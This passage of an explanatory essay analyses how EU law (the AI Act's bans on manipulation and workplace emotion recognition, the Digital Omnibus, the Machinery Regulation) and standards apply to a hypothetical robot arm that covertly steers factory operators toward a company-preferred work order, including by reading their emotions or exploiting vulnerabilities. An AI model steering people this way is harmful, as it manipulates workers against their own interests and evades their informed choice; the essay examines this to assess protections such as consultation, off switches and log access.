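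In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) similarly argues that the Act covers accumulated harm but is unlikely to stop chatbots from manipulating people through many seemingly minor conversations. Franklin and colleagues identify another gap in the ban, which concerns behaviour and not preferences. If the arm gradually made the operator like starting with A, the operator might later choose A without further steering. It would then be hard to trace the eventual strain to a particular distorted decision.

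Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only if the AI materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative technique. It might fit better if the arm had learned that an operator with a disability gives way more readily and pushed A harder for that reason.

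The ban on manipulation has no exception for employers. Under the recitals, it should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as physical rehabilitation, and ordinary lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A company that tells operators about the arm's aim and the extra reaches is outside the ban because it would be hard to show that their decision was uninformed. If the company simply ordered them to use A, they would be just as tired, and the question would fall under ordinary workplace safety law.

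### Inferring emotions and intentions at work

A second ban is much easier to apply because it doesn't require harm. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot arm that reads an operator's face for frustration and offers A when they seem too annoyed to argue would probably be illegal even if nobody ever took A.

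The Commission reads the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or posture. It reads the safety exception narrowly, and its guidelines reject general monitoring of employees' stress as a safety measure. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions under the Act. A robot arm could therefore slow down because the operator's movements show tiredness, but the company would risk breaching the ban if the software labelled the same movements as boredom.

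The ban does not cover ordinary intention inference, because inferring that someone is about to pick up B is not inferring an emotion. However, the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers emotions *or intentions* from biometric data. Companies that use such systems have to tell the people exposed to them, and the Act lists these systems as high-risk, so they will have to meet stricter requirements. Biometric data includes data about behavioural characteristics, so a robot that predicts choices from gaze and hand movements might seem to qualify.

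It is unclear whether lawmakers meant to cover that. The recital on this definition lists happiness, anger and shame as examples of "emotions or intentions", and none of these resembles a plan to pick up a part. It also excludes the mere detection of obvious gestures and movements unless the system uses them to infer emotions, so a robot that detects a reach towards B is probably outside the definition. One that estimates from someone's gaze whether they will give in is more likely to be covered. A company that isn't sure could tell operators what the system infers, which would take little effort.

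### A possible gap for safety software

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation may not apply to some robots. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which moved machinery to a list of products regulated mainly by their own sectors' laws. According to the text on EUR-Lex, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 of the Act apply to AI that is high-risk because of its role in such products. These do not include Article 5, which contains the bans.

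This depends on whether the software is a safety component. The new rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used solely for purposes such as non-safety user assistance or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that only chooses which tray to fetch from, and can't hurt anyone by choosing badly, would not be a safety component, but the ban on manipulation would still apply to it.

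If the same software also tracked the operator's hands to prevent collisions, it could be high-risk, and the Act, read literally, would no longer ban it from manipulating the operator. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have meant to allow a robot to manipulate people because it also prevents collisions, and a court might treat the steering software as a separate system. According to recital 42 of the Omnibus, however, the Act's application to these machines should be limited to the listed provisions. The rules that classify safety components as high-risk don't apply until 2 August 2028, so this gap in the ban may not arise before then.

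### What machinery law and standards require

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. As of December 2026, the older Machinery Directive is still in force. The regulation's amended text covers machinery, safety components and several related products (EUR-Lex, 2026). Most of its requirements concern physical dangers, but its section on ergonomics comes close to addressing influence.

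Manufacturers have to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and psychological stress as far as possible, partly by not letting the machine set the work rate. Where relevant, they also have to adapt some autonomous, self-evolving machines to communicate their planned actions, and the reasons for them, in a way operators can understand. A robot that keeps learning how its partners respond, as RILI does, might fall under this rule.

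The rule doesn't specify how complete the "why" must be. "Fetching A for the next step" and "Fetching A because the company wants you to start with it" are both explanations, but only the second would help an operator notice the steering. Because the rule is in a section on ergonomics, a manufacturer could argue that the first is enough. The duty to explain falls on the manufacturer. An employer who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, but the regulation defines substantial modification by its effect on safety. Changing the reward so that more people start with A probably wouldn't count unless it created a new danger or increased an existing one.

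Under the Omnibus, the Commission must also add requirements for high-risk AI to machinery law by 2 August 2028. These must reflect, among other things, the AI Act's rules on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). EUROGIP (2026), a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, reported in July that there were still no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation. Harmonised standards are technical standards that manufacturers can follow to show that they comply with the law.

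ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, is less directly relevant. The 2025 edition has one part on the robots themselves and another on installing and using them. The second part incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on how hard a robot may press against different parts of the body. The standard helps to protect an operator who reaches past the arm for B, but it doesn't address whether the arm's movements are designed to make them take A. A planner like SLIDE, which influences people as much as it can while avoiding collisions, could be consistent with the standard's safety aim. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

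IEEE, a professional engineering organisation, started project P7008 in 2017 to write a standard for "ethically driven nudging" by robots and other autonomous systems. It is the only one of these three documents whose main subject is influence. Its definition of a nudge is broader than the usual one because it includes both open and hidden attempts to influence behaviour or emotions. As of December 2026, the project does not appear to have published a standard, so it imposes no requirements. Even a finished standard would probably be voluntary.

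Northern Ireland shows that machinery law can apply without the AI Act's bans. It left the EU with the rest of the United Kingdom but still follows some EU product rules. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, the Machinery Regulation applies there, as does the part of the Omnibus that amends it, but the rest of the Omnibus does not. An operator in Belfast may therefore have a right to a machine that explains its planned actions, but not the protection of the EU's specific ban on manipulative AI.

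### Consultation, an off switch and access to logs

A single operator has little power to refuse a robot, so it makes sense to discuss the robot's aim with the whole workforce before it arrives. Operators could ask what the arm is rewarded for, test it at the bench, and agree on how much it may shift their choices. They might accept order A in return for longer breaks. A company that only wants to save 3 seconds could ask them why order A is tiring and move the tray.

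The 1989 EU framework directive on safety and health at work already requires employers to consult workers or their representatives on how new technology will affect health and safety. That would cover the awkward reaches but not necessarily a harmless preference for A. Consultation doesn't normally include a veto. German law goes further and gives works councils a say in decisions about technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which would probably include an arm that logs every reach.

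The AI Act will also require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. This could cover a robot arm that allocates tasks according to each person's behaviour or evaluates their performance, because the Act lists such systems as high-risk. The duty will apply to these systems from 2 December 2027. But the new AI requirements for machinery don't have to reflect it, so employers may not have to inform workers whose robot is high-risk only because of its safety software. Employers also have to support AI literacy among staff who use AI, under the version of that duty on EUR-Lex. They don't have to bring anyone to a particular level, and a general course on AI might never mention what the arm is designed to do.

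No EU rule seems to give operators a general right to switch off the arm's anticipation and make it wait until they ask for a part. Machinery law generally requires an emergency stop, but that stops the arm altogether. For high-risk AI, the AI Act requires that the people assigned to oversee a system can disregard its output or stop it, but at a factory the overseer could be a supervisor instead of the operator. The GDPR gives people a right to object to some uses of their data, although an employer can continue if it has compelling grounds.

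Using the switch would also slow the operator down. If early help saves 3 seconds on each of 400 products, an operator who turns it off loses 20 minutes per shift, and one who is paid per product might never use the switch. A better switch would let the operator refuse the steering but keep the early help, so that the arm fetches only the part it predicts the operator wants.

Operators could check what the arm had been doing if they had access to logs of the software's predictions, the parts the arm fetched and the parts they took. If the arm kept fetching A when the software predicted B, the operator would have good evidence that it wasn't just fetching the part they were expected to choose. The same evidence could help show that the arm had caused them to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, which is one of the conditions for the ban on manipulation.

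Operators in the EU can already request a copy of their personal data under the GDPR. The copy should include recordings of their movements and probably the predictions about them, but not necessarily the arm's reward function. Other rules require companies to keep records but don't give operators access to them. The AI Act will require employers to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation requires some software-based safety systems to record data on safety-related decisions to show authorities that the machine complies.

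Few operators would have time to read 400 log entries per shift, so their representatives could receive team totals instead, which would also reveal less about individuals. A log detailed enough to prove that the arm steered someone also records how often that person hesitated, and the company can read it. Any agreement on access should therefore specify who else may see the log and prohibit using it to judge individual operators.
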